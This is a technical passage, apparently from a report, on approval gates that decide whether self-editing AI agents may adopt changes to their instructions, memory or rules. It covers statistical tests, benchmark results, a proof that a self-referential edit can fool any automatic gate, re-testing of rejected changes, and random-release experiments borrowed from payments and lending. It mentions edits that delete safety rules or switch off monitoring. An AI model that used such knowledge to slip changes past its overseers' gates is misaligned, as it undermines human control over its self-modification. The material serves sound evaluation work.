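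The 29% figure depends heavily on how many tasks the edit breaks. If the edit fixed 3% of tasks and broke none, the gain would still be 3 points, but a paired test would approve it about 72% of the time. If it fixed 16.5% and broke 13.5%, the gain would be the same, but the chance of approval would drop to 19%. Developers therefore can't work out how likely their gate is to miss an improvement if they know only its size.

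The paired test needs about 1,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of approving the original edit. With only 40 tasks, the number used in several of these studies, it would approve the edit about 5% of the time. Wu and colleagues also give a formula for a more cautious test, which makes no assumption about how often the two versions will differ. That test needs about 20,000 tasks to have the same 80% chance.

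Experiments with small test sets have found similar results. So and colleagues measured how often their gates approved an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points, using 40 tasks per decision. The paired test approved it 8% of the time and the greedy rule 96% of the time. Raising the paired test's threshold from 5% to 20% increased its approval rate to 54%. But at that threshold it also approved 17% of edits that deleted a backup safety rule. This damage didn't show up in the test because another rule still prevented the harm.

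### Recall and final performance in six settings

The best evidence on how many improvements these gates miss comes from the experiments that Gao and colleagues published with TRUST in November 2026. They tested five gates on HotpotQA (questions that require several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading comprehension) and APPS (programming problems), each with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They ran each agent for 30 rounds, repeated every run with five random seeds, and measured recall and final gains on 300 held-out examples that the gates never used.

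| Benchmark and model | Recall: greedy | Recall: PACE | Recall: TRUST | Gain: greedy | Gain: PACE | Gain: TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 40% | 13% | 18% | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 58% | 16% | 21% | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 60% | 7% | 12% | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen | 56% | 5% | 11% | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 51% | 5% | 12% | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 |
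| APPS, Qwen | 38% | 4% | 13% | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 |

(Gains are in percentage points.)

The other two gates were versions of SGM. SGM-B approved nothing, and SGM-H approved three edits across all 30 runs, even though the researchers allowed each gate a 50% chance of a bad approval per run. SGM-H approved so few because its formula requires a large improvement. With 40 tasks, an edit would have to beat the current version by about 32 points in the first round and 52 points in the last.

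On APPS with DeepSeek, TRUST accepted only 12% of the improvements and the greedy rule accepted 51%, yet the agent did about equally well under both. It finished 0.7 points ahead under TRUST, which is well within the noise. TRUST was ahead in four of the six settings. The clearest exception is DROP with DeepSeek, where the greedy rule finished 4.8 points ahead, so missed improvements may have mattered there.

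One reason is that a few edits probably accounted for most of the available gain. Gao and colleagues deliberately started each agent with serious weaknesses. For example, the starting instructions for HotpotQA told the agent to answer every question with the title of the first article it saw. Fixing an instruction like that improves the agent much more than a typical edit does, and even a strict gate can detect a gain that large. An agent that already works well may have only small improvements left, and the same gates could miss a larger share of the available gain.

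The greedy rule also lost some of its gains. In one APPS run, it approved an edit that told the agent to check its program against the first example in the problem before finishing. The edit improved four of the 40 validation problems and made two worse, raising the validation score from 60.5% to 64.5%, but the score on the 300 held-out problems fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. On average, 46% of the edits the greedy rule approved were not improvements, compared with 3% for TRUST.

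Rejecting a real improvement can lead to a better final score, though the example here comes from a single HotpotQA run. TRUST rejected a helpful edit because the edit left the instruction about the first title in place. The gate later approved a better edit, and the agent finished with a score of 47.2%. A version of TRUST without the language model's advice approved the original edit, and the agent finished at 44.0%.

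Gao and colleagues also varied the tolerated loss on HotpotQA with DeepSeek. Raising it from 10 to 15 points increased TRUST's recall from 18% to 66%, but the final gain stayed at 11.6 points, and 58% of the looser gate's approvals were not improvements. Lowering the tolerated loss to 5 points reduced recall to 2% and the final gain to 4.9 points.

The recall figures in this experiment also count some edits that weren't real improvements. The researchers counted an edit as an improvement if it scored even slightly higher on the 300 held-out examples. An edit that makes no difference would pass that test nearly half the time, and a good gate should usually reject it. TRUST may therefore have approved a higher share of the worthwhile improvements than 11% to 21%, though the published figures don't show how much higher.

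The recall figures for different gates aren't strictly comparable either, because each gate's decisions affected what the agent proposed next. An agent under SGM-B still had all its original weaknesses in round 30, while an agent under the greedy rule had usually fixed them early and was looking for smaller gains. To compare the gates fairly, researchers would have to run every gate on the same edits, which is possible in studies that re-test every rejected candidate.

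### Why no automatic gate can rule out both errors

With enough test tasks, a statistical gate can make both kinds of error rare. Gao and colleagues prove that TRUST's recall approaches 100% as the number of tasks grows, if the tolerated loss is above zero, each round uses only a small part of the task pool, and the agent keeps finding improvements. However, the theorem by Moser and colleagues rules out a perfect automatic gate when an edit can be any program.

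Their proof constructs an edit that the gate must misjudge. Suppose a program is good if it eventually outputs 1 and bad otherwise, and the current version outputs 0. The edited version runs a copy of the gate on its own code. It outputs 0 if the gate approves it, which makes the approval false, and 1 if the gate rejects it, which makes the rejection false. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

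Several obvious ways around the theorem fail. A gate that makes random choices still can't keep its chance of error below one third on every possible edit. Keeping the gate's code secret makes an edit it misjudges harder to find, but such an edit still exists. Moser and colleagues also show that asking for less doesn't help, for example by requiring a procedure only to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program of the kind it covers, but people make both kinds of error too.

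A gate could instead approve only edits that are formally proven to be improvements. If its proof system is sound, this gate would never make a false approval, but Moser and colleagues show that it would miss infinitely many real improvements.

Ordinary limits on testing remove the problem. If the number of proposals is fixed, and so is the time allowed to produce and run each one, the gate can test them all and pick one that scores higher. The self-referential program no longer works because it has to run the whole gate inside itself, which exceeds the time limit. Most real gates already have limits like these, so the low recall in the experiments comes from small, noisy test sets and cautious thresholds, not from the theorem.

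But these limits apply only to the score measured within the time limit. Moser and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 20 tasks and ten rounds of edits. The first version of the agent solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each edit makes the agent solve one task quickly and stop solving another altogether. The measured score rises from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve falls from 20 to 10. A gate that made no errors on the measured score would approve all ten edits and reject an edit that reversed the damage. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

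## Re-testing rejected changes

In 2026, several groups re-tested rejected changes to agents that edit their own instructions or memory, and found that the gates had rejected some real improvements. But test scores vary a lot from run to run, so a re-test can be wrong in the same ways as the gate it checks.

### The procedure

1. Archive every rejected change, along with the exact version of the system it was meant for, the gate's scores and the reason for the rejection.
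2. Draw a random sample from the archive.
3. Run each sampled change on held-out tasks against the version it was meant for, with the same tasks and the same number of attempts for both.
4. Run the unchanged version a second time, to see how much two runs of the same system differ.
5. Count the changes that beat the unchanged version by more than noise would explain, and scale the count up to the whole archive.

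*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that automates the archive. It records every discarded change in an append-only log, along with the check it failed, and can rebuild the agent's earlier states from that log. It also stores model and tool responses, so it can replay an old run without calling a model again. Replaying recovers the old version, but a rejected change would make the agent act differently, and the developer would have to pay for new model calls. Recording the failed check saves some of that money, because the developer doesn't need to re-test patches that crashed in the sandbox.

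The sample of rejected changes should be random. If engineers choose which changes to re-test, they will pick the ones they always thought promising, and the result will overstate how many of the rejected changes were good. A developer considering a slightly looser gate can sample more heavily from changes near the threshold, as long as it records each change's probability of selection and weights the results by the inverse of that probability.

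Re-testing needs a second run of the unchanged version, because results can vary even when nothing has changed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, which describes the memory-editing system Recuris, re-ran an identical version of a customer-service agent on tasks that it had solved at every attempt. The second time, the agent failed at least once on 25.9% of them. After updates that the gate had accepted, the figure was only 9.5%, which would have looked like damage without the identical re-run for comparison.

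Extra runs on the same tasks don't make up for having too few tasks. Lin and colleagues tested one skill document in 50 trading runs on each of two market episodes. On an episode similar to those the agent had learned from, the agent did better with the document than without it in 43 runs. On a less familiar episode, it did worse with the document in 48 runs. A developer who tested only on the first episode would have become increasingly confident that the document helped, even though it usually hurt performance on the second.

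The count in step 5 also needs a correction, because some useless changes will pass the re-test by luck and some good ones will fail it. If *q* is the share of re-tested changes that pass, α is the chance that a change with no benefit passes, and π is the chance that a beneficial one passes, then the share of beneficial changes is

$$p = \frac{q - \alpha}{\pi - \alpha}$$

The imaginary gate approved 34 beneficial changes and rejected 60 changes of unknown value. If the developer re-tests 30 of the 60 and 9 pass, scaling up gives an estimate of 18 false rejections and a recall of 65%. But if the re-test passes 5% of the changes that bring no benefit and only 60% of those that do, *p* is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 45%, which means about 27 false rejections and a recall of 56%. With a sample this small, recall could still be anywhere from about 42% to 73%, a narrower range than the 36%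 to 100% the developer started with.

The developer can estimate α from repeated runs of the unchanged version, and π by re-testing a few changes it already knows are helpful. If it only wants the average value of the rejected changes, it can skip the correction and average all the re-test results, including the negative ones, because random errors tend to cancel out.

### EvoPathBench

Lin and colleagues ran the most complete re-test so far in a trading study with their benchmark, EvoPathBench (September 2026). At each update, the agent proposed several new skill documents, and an acceptance rule either saved one or kept the current document. They used every candidate's held-out results to compare an open rule with a safeguarded one that also checked for improvement and regressions.

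| Measure | Meaning | Open | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often validation and held-out results agreed | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Capture | Share of the possible gain that the agent obtained | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Precision | Share of accepted updates that improved held-out results | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Recall | Share of beneficial candidates that the rule selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Harmful | Accepted updates that made held-out results worse | 12.4% | 6.2% |
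| Missed | Better candidates that the rule turned down | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved harmful approvals, but missed improvements rose from 0% to 16.5%. Agreement barely changed, so the safeguarded rule was no better at predicting which documents would work. Harmful approvals fell mainly because the rule approved less overall. In a related comparison, the share of updates at which the agent saved a new document fell by about 61 percentage points.

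The open rule had a missed-improvement rate of 0.0% but a recall of only 52.9%, probably because it could save only one document at a time, so a good candidate that lost to another didn't count as missed. The rule still failed to capture 31% of the possible gain, so poor choices between candidates would have lost the agent a good deal of it even without a strict gate. The safeguards added about 22 percentage points to that loss.

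Even so, the safeguarded agents finished with better scores, by 0.37 points on familiar kinds of episode and 1.42 on less familiar ones, and they forgot less of what they had learned earlier. The score is the percentage return on the agent's trades, with deductions for breaking the rules or taking excessive losses. These differences are large for this benchmark, where the best self-editing method beat an agent that never updated itself by 1.60 and 0.54 points. As with TRUST and PACE, the final agent was good even though the gate missed many improvements.

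A small test set can make a safeguard stricter than it looks. SkillBoost, one of the methods in the study, rejects a skill document if scores fall on at least 25% of the validation tasks. After one change in how the simulated market worked, the agent proposed a document that scored 12.1 points higher on the one task from the new market and 2.9 points lower on average on the earlier tasks. The published averages imply that there were only four validation tasks, so a lower score on one was enough to reject a document. SkillBoost rejected all four candidates and left the agent with no skill document.

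Whether that was a false rejection depends on whether the new market conditions last. If they do, the document was probably valuable, but if the old conditions return, it could have done harm. A re-test would favour the gate's decision if it used mostly old tasks, and the document if it used mostly new ones. The held-out tasks therefore have to resemble the work the agent will face, which the developer may not know yet.

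### Recording the verdict without enforcing it

Another option is to record the gate's verdict but adopt the change anyway in a test environment, so that every verdict is paired with an outcome. Later changes then also build on the ones the gate would have rejected, which doesn't happen when a developer re-tests archived changes one at a time.

The Recuris researchers tried both methods. In the runs where the gate was enforced, it rejected 18 candidates. It tested them on only 10 to 14 tasks, which is why its results had the noise of about 12 points mentioned earlier. The results for all 18 were consistent with no effect, and 17 were within the range that an unchanged agent would produce.

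Three of the 18 rejected changes later showed clear gains on 86 held-out tasks, so the gate wrongly rejected at least three. If all 18 had been useless, chance would normally have produced at most one such result. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* concludes that the gate discards noise, not demonstrated gains. That is fair given the evidence available at the time, but a change can be worth adopting even if 12 tasks are too few to demonstrate it.

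The larger re-test used 86 tasks with four attempts at each. Two runs of the unchanged agent had the same average score, but the margin of error was still about 7 points either way. The confirmed gains were between 9 and 17 points. If some of the other 15 candidates improved the score by only 3 or 4 points, this re-test would probably have missed them too.

In the run described earlier, where the gate's verdict had no effect, all three versions beat the starting memory by at least 14.5 points, although the gate had marked two of the three patches as harmful. Each version contained the patches before it, so the first patch may have brought nearly all of the gain. The three versions were at most 3.5 points apart, which is within the noise. The run shows that the two patches did no harm on the scale the gate reported, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

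The three patches weren't a representative sample of rejected changes either. Each had already passed a separate check that it fixed the failures it was written for, and the researchers kept that check in place. A developer who copies this design should expect worse results from changes that fail both checks.

The researchers also found from the logs that a technical fault had kept the agent from using one candidate memory on any of the 86 tasks. The candidate had scored 3.8 points above the starting memory, which is within the noise, and the score alone looked like a sign that the agent was running out of improvements. Re-testing a change that never took effect does not test the idea behind it, so the developer needs to check that the change was active.

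Without re-tests, it can be hard to tell whether a gate is too strict or there are too few good proposals. When the researchers applied the same method to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the gate admitted no patches in 13 runs. They attribute this to the tasks' lack of shared structure, which meant a lesson from one was little use on another. That is plausible, but a gate that was too strict would produce the same result.

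### Trying a stricter rule on stored results

A developer that has scored a set of versions can try other approval rules on them with almost no extra work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beneath the Surface* with 16 pools of four versions each. Each pool came from one run of a self-improving agent and contained the original agent, the version the run finally chose, the last version, and one from about halfway through. The runs covered four improvement methods, two agents (MiniSWE and Codex) and two benchmarks (banking customer service and command-line tasks).

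The researchers compared each method's original rule with a stricter one. Three of the four original rules admitted any version that completed its evaluation. The stricter rule required a version to have a higher average score than the incumbent and capped the average regression at 5 points. The researchers then used separate tasks to find which of the four versions was best.

The original rules kept the best version in 15 of the 16 pools, and the stricter rule kept it in six. The count of six overstates how well the stricter rule did, because in three of those pools the best version was the original agent, which no rule could reject. In the other 13 pools, the original rules kept the best version 12 times and the stricter rule three times. The stricter rule approved nothing in nine pools, and in six of those it had rejected the best version.

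A rule that keeps every version will always keep the best one, so the researchers also divided each success by the number of versions kept. This gives the chance that a version picked at random from those kept is the best one.

| Benchmark and agent | Original rules | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| Banking, Codex | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Command line, MiniSWE | 25.0% | 12.5% |
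| Command line, Codex | 43.8% | 50.0% |

On this measure, the stricter rule did worse with MiniSWE and better with Codex. The improvement with Codex came entirely from pools where the original agent was best and the stricter rule correctly approved nothing. In pools that contained a change worth approving, the stricter rule mostly did worse.

Noise probably explains many of the stricter rule's rejections. The rule caps the total of the drops on individual tasks and ignores the gains, so random gains can't offset random drops. It also judged each version on only two attempts per task. The original MiniSWE agent succeeded in 27.4% of its attempts at the banking tasks but solved 39.2% of the tasks at least once in two attempts, so its results often changed from one attempt to the next. Those figures imply that an identical copy of the agent would show an average regression of roughly 9 points,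 nearly twice the cap.

The replay doesn't show how much value the stricter rule lost, though. If the four versions in every pool had been equally good, a later version would still have come out on top by chance in about 12 of the 16 pools, and one actually did in 13. The top version in a pool may therefore have been only slightly better than the others, or no better at all.

### Rejected rules that had fixed a failure

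Some rejected changes do what they were meant to do but also break something else. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. The gate replays up to three sessions with that kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, in which some part of the agent's work had gone well. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools. A rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and the gate rejects it if any score in any session falls by 0.05 or more.

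After replay, the gate approved 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 hadn't fixed the failure. The other 211, or 55%, had fixed it but lowered a score on protected behaviour, in one case by 0.60. A gate that checked only for the fix would have approved all 211. If the damage was real and serious, most of these rejections were correct, and a developer who counted them as lost improvements would badly overestimate how many good changes the gate had rejected.

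However, these verdicts come from the gate's own replay, not from a later re-test. The gate compares each replay with the original session, and the system had chosen those sessions by their scores, saving failures because they scored badly and protecting other results because they scored well. If the agent ran again with no new rule, the low scores would tend to rise and the high ones to fall, which would look the same as a rule that fixes one thing and damages another.

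A harmless rule also has many chances to fail, because the gate compares five measures in each of five sessions, or 25 comparisons in all. If each comparison independently had a 3% chance of showing a large enough fall from noise alone, the gate would reject a harmless rule 53% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. Replaying the same sessions with no new rule would show how many of the 211 conflicts were noise.

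The gate probably also missed some harmful rules. It replayed at most two protected sessions each time and did not choose the ones most relevant to the new rule, so some of the 420 approved rules may have done damage elsewhere.

A rejection can also be wrong when the change does real damage, because the value *Y* is an average over all the agent's work. A rule that fixes a failure in 10% of sessions and causes one in 1% is worth having, unless the new failures are much more serious. This gate would reject the rule if the replay included one of the damaged sessions. To decide which of the 211 were false rejections, the researchers would need to know how common and how serious each kind of failure was.

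### From test scores to the cost of rejection

A developer who re-tests many rejected changes will be drawn to the best results, which are usually the luckiest. Suppose 20 rejected changes are all worth nothing, and each re-test has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of them will appear to be worth about 7.5 points. If the developer adds up only the positive results, the gate will appear to have lost about 32 points. Testing the apparent winners again on fresh tasks removes most of this error.

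The capture figures from EvoPathBench may have the same problem. The possible gain is the score of the candidate that did best on the held-out episodes, so it includes some of that candidate's good luck. The true possible gain was probably smaller, in which case both rules captured more of it than 69.0% and 47.2%. The comparison between the two rules should be more reliable than either figure alone.

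Held-out tasks also become less reliable as they are reused. When a developer revives a change or adjusts the gate because of a re-test, the tasks in that re-test have influenced the system, and later scores on them will be too high. In one run reported by Nakajima, a gain of 18 percentage points on the tasks used for development shrank to 4 on held-out tasks. A developer who re-tests regularly will need new tasks, and should reserve some that never influence a decision.

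Even results on fresh tasks from the same benchmark can mislead about how a change will perform in deployment. In *Beneath the Surface*, all four methods raised MiniSWE's average success rate by 1.8 to 4.4 points on the command-line benchmark used for development. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming jobs, all four improved versions did slightly worse than the original agent. If a gate had rejected those versions, a re-test would have counted four false rejections on the first benchmark and none on DeepSWE. Only real use can show which count is closer to the truth, which is a reason to release some rejected changes at random.

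The value of a change also depends on which other changes are in place. Wang and colleagues split one improved MiniSWE agent into two parts, a better interface to its tools and a set of instructions for serving customers. On the banking tasks, the interface alone raised the success rate by 7.0 points and the instructions alone by 4.6, but the two together raised it by only 5.2. A developer who rejected both, re-tested them separately and added the gains would estimate the loss at 11.6 points, more than twice the actual 5.2.

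Changes that hurt individually can also help when combined. On the command-line tasks, the researchers split an improved Codex agent into new instructions and a change to how it set up its working environment. Alone, the parts made the agent 0.8 and 1.9 points worse than the original, but together they made it 2.7 points better. These differences are small enough that noise could explain some of them. If they are real, re-testing each part separately would confirm its rejection, and the developer would miss the improvement.

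Changes can also become harmful as they pile up. In one run by Tayebati and colleagues, the agent's average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. On a scale of 0 to 1, the agent went from scoring 0.017 higher than an agent without the rules to scoring 0.016 lower, although each rule had passed the gate. The researchers suggest that the rules may have conflicted or competed for the agent's attention. Adding 50 rejected rules could have made this worse, even if most of them looked useful when tested separately.

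Re-testing rejected changes in groups would catch some of these effects. But to measure the long-run loss, the developer has to run the whole improvement process under each gate and compare the final systems, as Lin and colleagues did with their two acceptance rules. That takes many runs, because the final system depends so much on the path taken to reach it. Lin and colleagues gave one method the same five learning episodes in three different orders. Compared with an agent that never updated itself, the method finished 5.6 points ahead in one order, 0.9 ahead in another, and 3.9 behind in the third.

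## Releasing some rejected changes at random

A re-test shows how a rejected change performs on test tasks. To learn how it performs in real use, the developer has to release it, and the fairest way to choose which rejected changes to release is at random. Some lenders and at least one payment company have done this with cases they would normally refuse. It usually causes some losses, because many rejected cases are bad, but it produces real outcomes for a representative sample of them.

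### Why the draw has to be random

As with re-testing, choosing at random stops engineers from picking the changes they always thought promising. It also keeps unrecorded reasons for rejection from biasing the estimate.

If a developer releases a tenth of all rejected changes at random, the released changes will have the same average value as the ones that stay rejected, apart from chance differences whose likely size is easy to calculate. This holds even when nobody recorded why the changes were rejected. Suppose reviewers rejected 60 edits because of an unrecorded rumour that a module was about to be removed. About six of those edits would be released, so they would make up about the same share of the released changes as of the rejected ones. The same is true of every other unrecorded reason, including reasons nobody has thought of.

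Releasing some rejected changes at random avoids assumptions that the other methods need. Estimates from past records or from comparisons between reviewers depend on assumptions about what the reviewers knew, and re-testing a random sample depends on test scores matching results in use.

### The procedure

1. Set aside the classes of change that nobody may release, such as edits that switch off monitoring or could do irreversible harm.
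2. Fix a release probability for every other rejected change. It can depend on anything in the records, such as how close the change came to passing, but it can't be zero.
3. Log the probability and the gate's original decision before the draw. If engineers fill in the probability afterwards, the result may influence what they write.
4. Let software make the draw, and record every case in which somebody overrides it.
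5. Give each released change to a limited share of users or tasks, chosen at random, and keep a way to roll it back.
6. Measure the difference between those users or tasks and similar ones on the current system.
7. Divide each result by the change's release probability and add up the results.

The estimate covers only changes that had some chance of release. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 180,903 came from people with credit scores below 660, and none led to a loan. Because there are no outcomes to weight, the records can't show how such borrowers would have done. Likewise, a developer won't learn how changes in the classes it sets aside in step 1 would have done.

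### Cost and precision in the 1,000-change example

The strict gate in the 1,000-change example rejected 900 changes, of which 305 would have added 2 units each and 595 would have subtracted 3 each. If the developer releases 45 of the 900 at random, about 15 will be beneficial and 30 harmful. The experiment will lose about 59 units on average, a third of the 175 units that the strict gate gains in a year.

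In return, the developer learns that about 34% of the rejected changes are beneficial, give or take 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. That puts the gate's recall between about 18% and 34%. Without the experiment, recall could have been anywhere from 10% to 100%. To get the margin down to 5 points at the same confidence level, the developer would have to release about 340 changes and lose roughly 450 units.

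Experimenting on only the 200 marginal changes, which the looser gate would approve and the strict gate rejects, does less harm. Releasing 50 of them gains about 50 units on average and shows that 80% are beneficial, give or take 11 points. If each beneficial change gains 2 units and each harmful one loses 3, a group of changes is worth approving when more than 60% of them are beneficial. The whole range from 69% to 91% is above 60%, so the developer can loosen the gate with some confidence. The first experiment could not have shown this, because it mixed the marginal changes with 700 others that were mostly harmful.

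Each of the 50 released changes had a one in four chance of release, so it stands for four changes. The 40 beneficial ones represent 160, the 10 harmful ones represent 40, and their combined value of 50 units represents 200. In general, the estimated total value of any gate is

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \,\text{in use}} \frac{a_i Y_i}{e_i}$$

where *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the measured value of change *i*, *e*<sub>i</sub> is the logged probability that it would go into use, and *a*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the gate under study would approve it and 0 if not. The formula works because a change with a release probability of one quarter contributes four times its value a quarter of the time and nothing the rest of the time, which averages out to its true value.

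The developer can also use different probabilities for different groups of rejected changes. The table shows the average result if it releases one in four of the marginal changes and one in 50 of the rest.

| Group | Changes | In use | Measured value | Weight | Estimated value of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the strict gate | 100 | 100 | 175 | 1 | 175 |
| Marginal | 200 | 50 | 50 | 4 | 200 |
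| Other rejected changes | 700 | 14 | −27.5 | 50 | −1,375 |

These results are enough to calculate the value of three gates. The strict gate is worth 175 units, the looser gate 375, and a gate that approves everything −1,000. The 64 releases also produce a net gain of about 22 units, because the gains from the marginal changes exceed the losses from the others.

The last row is much less reliable than the other two. About three of the 14 changes will be beneficial, which gives an estimate of 150 for the whole group, close to the true number of 145. If four happen to be beneficial, the estimate rises to 200.

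### Blocked payments at Stripe

Payment companies block charges that look fraudulent, but they can't then observe whether those charges were fraudulent. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat explained how the payment company Stripe dealt with this. A model gave each payment a fraud score and blocked those above 50. A year later, the company trained a new model with the same features and amount of data, and it performed much worse. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but Manapat attributed most of the decline to the first model blocking payments that the new model needed to learn from.

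The simplest remedy Manapat described is to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would have blocked and count each one 20 times. In the talk's invented example, 100,000 out of 1 million payments score above 50, the threshold for blocking, and the company lets 5,000 of them through. Of those, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate, so the model would block about 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and get through, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud.

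In the same figures, the 1,000 legitimate payments represent 20,000 that the model would reject, while 890,000 legitimate payments scored below 50. The model therefore approves about 98% of legitimate payments, which is its recall in the sense used here for AI changes. Stripe's later article, *How we built it*, puts wrongful blocks at 0.1% of legitimate payments but doesn't explain how the company measured them.

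Releasing a flat 5% of blocked payments wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommended a release probability that is highest just above the threshold and falls as the score rises, perhaps to one in 10,000 at a score of 100. A risk team might budget $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses, most of which should go on payments the model is unsure about. For every payment, the system logs the score, the release probability, the original decision and the action it took.

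The company can use those logs to test any number of other models or thresholds, whereas a conventional trial that splits traffic between two models compares only those two. Manapat's worked example weights four payments and finds that blocking scores above 62 instead of 50 would catch just as much fraud and block no legitimate payments, though four payments are too few to rely on. With a realistic number, the company can check how precise the estimate is by drawing payments from the log at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result 1,000 times. If the results vary widely, the company needs to release more payments.

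Steep release curves made Stripe's estimates of its model's accuracy unstable. Stripe calculated them over a rolling 90-day window. A single payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 had a weight of 10,000, so the estimate jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. A developer that almost never releases its worst-looking changes will have the same problem when it releases one.

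### Loans to rejected applicants

Two lenders that approved some applicants at random got very different results. The first was a South African company that made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment at eight branches in late 2004. Staff approved 1,405 new applicants in the normal way and sorted the rejected ones into two groups. They judged 705 to be hopeless, and these stayed rejected. For the other 787, a computer randomly chose which ones staff should approve, with a probability of 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse scores.

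Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the resulting 172 loans in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary loans. The extra loans earned an estimated profit of about $32 each, less than ordinary loans did but enough to satisfy the managers. Six to 12 months later, applicants the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it hadn't, although they also reported somewhat more stress. The results suggest the managers were right about their staff, at least for this middle group of applicants.

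However, staff followed only 53% of the computer's instructions to approve. Bad loans could reduce their pay, so they presumably refused the applicants who worried them most. The 172 borrowers were therefore not a random sample of the 787, and their repayment rate of 71.5% is probably higher than it would have been if all 787 had received loans. When measuring the effects on applicants, Karlan and Zinman avoid this problem by comparing everyone the computer selected with everyone it didn't, whether or not they got a loan.

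Reviewers could spoil a release experiment in the same way. Suppose they can veto half of the 50 marginal changes that the computer selects, and they veto eight of the ten harmful ones and 17 beneficial ones. Of the 25 changes that go into use, 23 (92%) are beneficial, so a developer who ignored the vetoes would overestimate how good the marginal changes are. If the developer instead counts each veto as zero and keeps the weight of four, the estimate is 160 units. This is the correct figure for what the developer would gain by asking reviewers to look again at all 200 marginal changes, but approving all 200 outright would gain 200 units.

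The second lender was Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, whatever their scores. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of borrowers it had accepted normally. Monedo normally accepted roughly 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample contained the same mix, about 73% to 84% of the people it normally rejected would have fallen behind. This calculation is rough because the mix in the published data is different. Monedo may still have refused many good borrowers, but loosening its gate a lot would have been a mistake.

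Monedo's sample included applicants it would have accepted anyway. A developer that already sees the results of its approved changes can learn more from the same number of releases by sampling only from rejected changes. But a sample of all applicants is ideal for checking other methods, and Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's for this. They note that very few studies in their field have had one.

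### How much to release over time

A developer learns more from its first few releases of a given kind of change than from later ones. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) works out what this means for a decision-maker who must get good results while still learning. If all cases are alike, the best rule is to approve them as long as the estimated success rate is above a threshold, which starts low and rises as outcomes accumulate. If there are several kinds of case, it is best to run a separate rule for each, so a developer might be strict with prompt edits, which it knows well, and lenient with a new kind of code edit.

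An example shows why leniency is useful early on. Suppose a new kind of change gains 2 units if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so approval makes sense if more than 60% succeed. The developer has seen one success and one failure, and estimates the success rate at 50%. Approving the next change loses half a unit on average. But if it succeeds, the estimate rises to two thirds, and approving ten more would then gain about 3.3 units on average. There is a 50% chance of that, so the approval is worth about 1.2 units after subtracting the initial expected loss. Suppose instead that the developer has seen ten successes and ten failures. The estimate is still 50%, but it would take six successes in a row to bring it above 60%. With only ten more changes to come, further approvals aren't worth the expected loss.

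Whether the developer should ever completely stop approving a certain kind of change depends on how it values the future. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, shows that if later gains count for less than earlier ones, the best rule may eventually reject all changes of that kind permanently. The developer then accepts the risk of having given up on good changes after bad luck. If only the average result over an unlimited future counts, the best rule always leaves some chance of approval.

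Both results assume that the true success rate never changes, which is unlikely for AI agents. A kind of edit that usually failed in January may usually work by June, because a better model is writing it. That is a good reason to keep releasing a few rejected changes even when the old results look conclusive.

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). The title comes from a toy problem in which a packing-plant worker learns to recognise bad apples by sight but finds out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) explains that Helmbold and colleagues proposed taking any ordinary learning method and randomly turning some of its rejections into approvals, less and less often.

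For example, a developer could release each rejected change with a probability of one divided by the square root of the number of rejections so far. The first rejected change would certainly be released, the fourth would have a probability of one half, and the hundredth would have a probability of one tenth. The developer would release about 62 of the first 1,000 rejected changes, but only about 137 of the next 9,000. This limits how many rejected changes are released, but the weight given to each one keeps growing. If the 10,000th rejected change is released, it stands for 100 rejected changes in the estimate.

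*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that if one of the rules under consideration is always right, and a learner can find it by randomising, then a learner that never randomises can find it too. But such a learner releases each case with a probability of either one or zero, so a developer can't weight the results to estimate how much the gate loses by rejecting good changes. That estimate still requires releasing some rejected changes at random.

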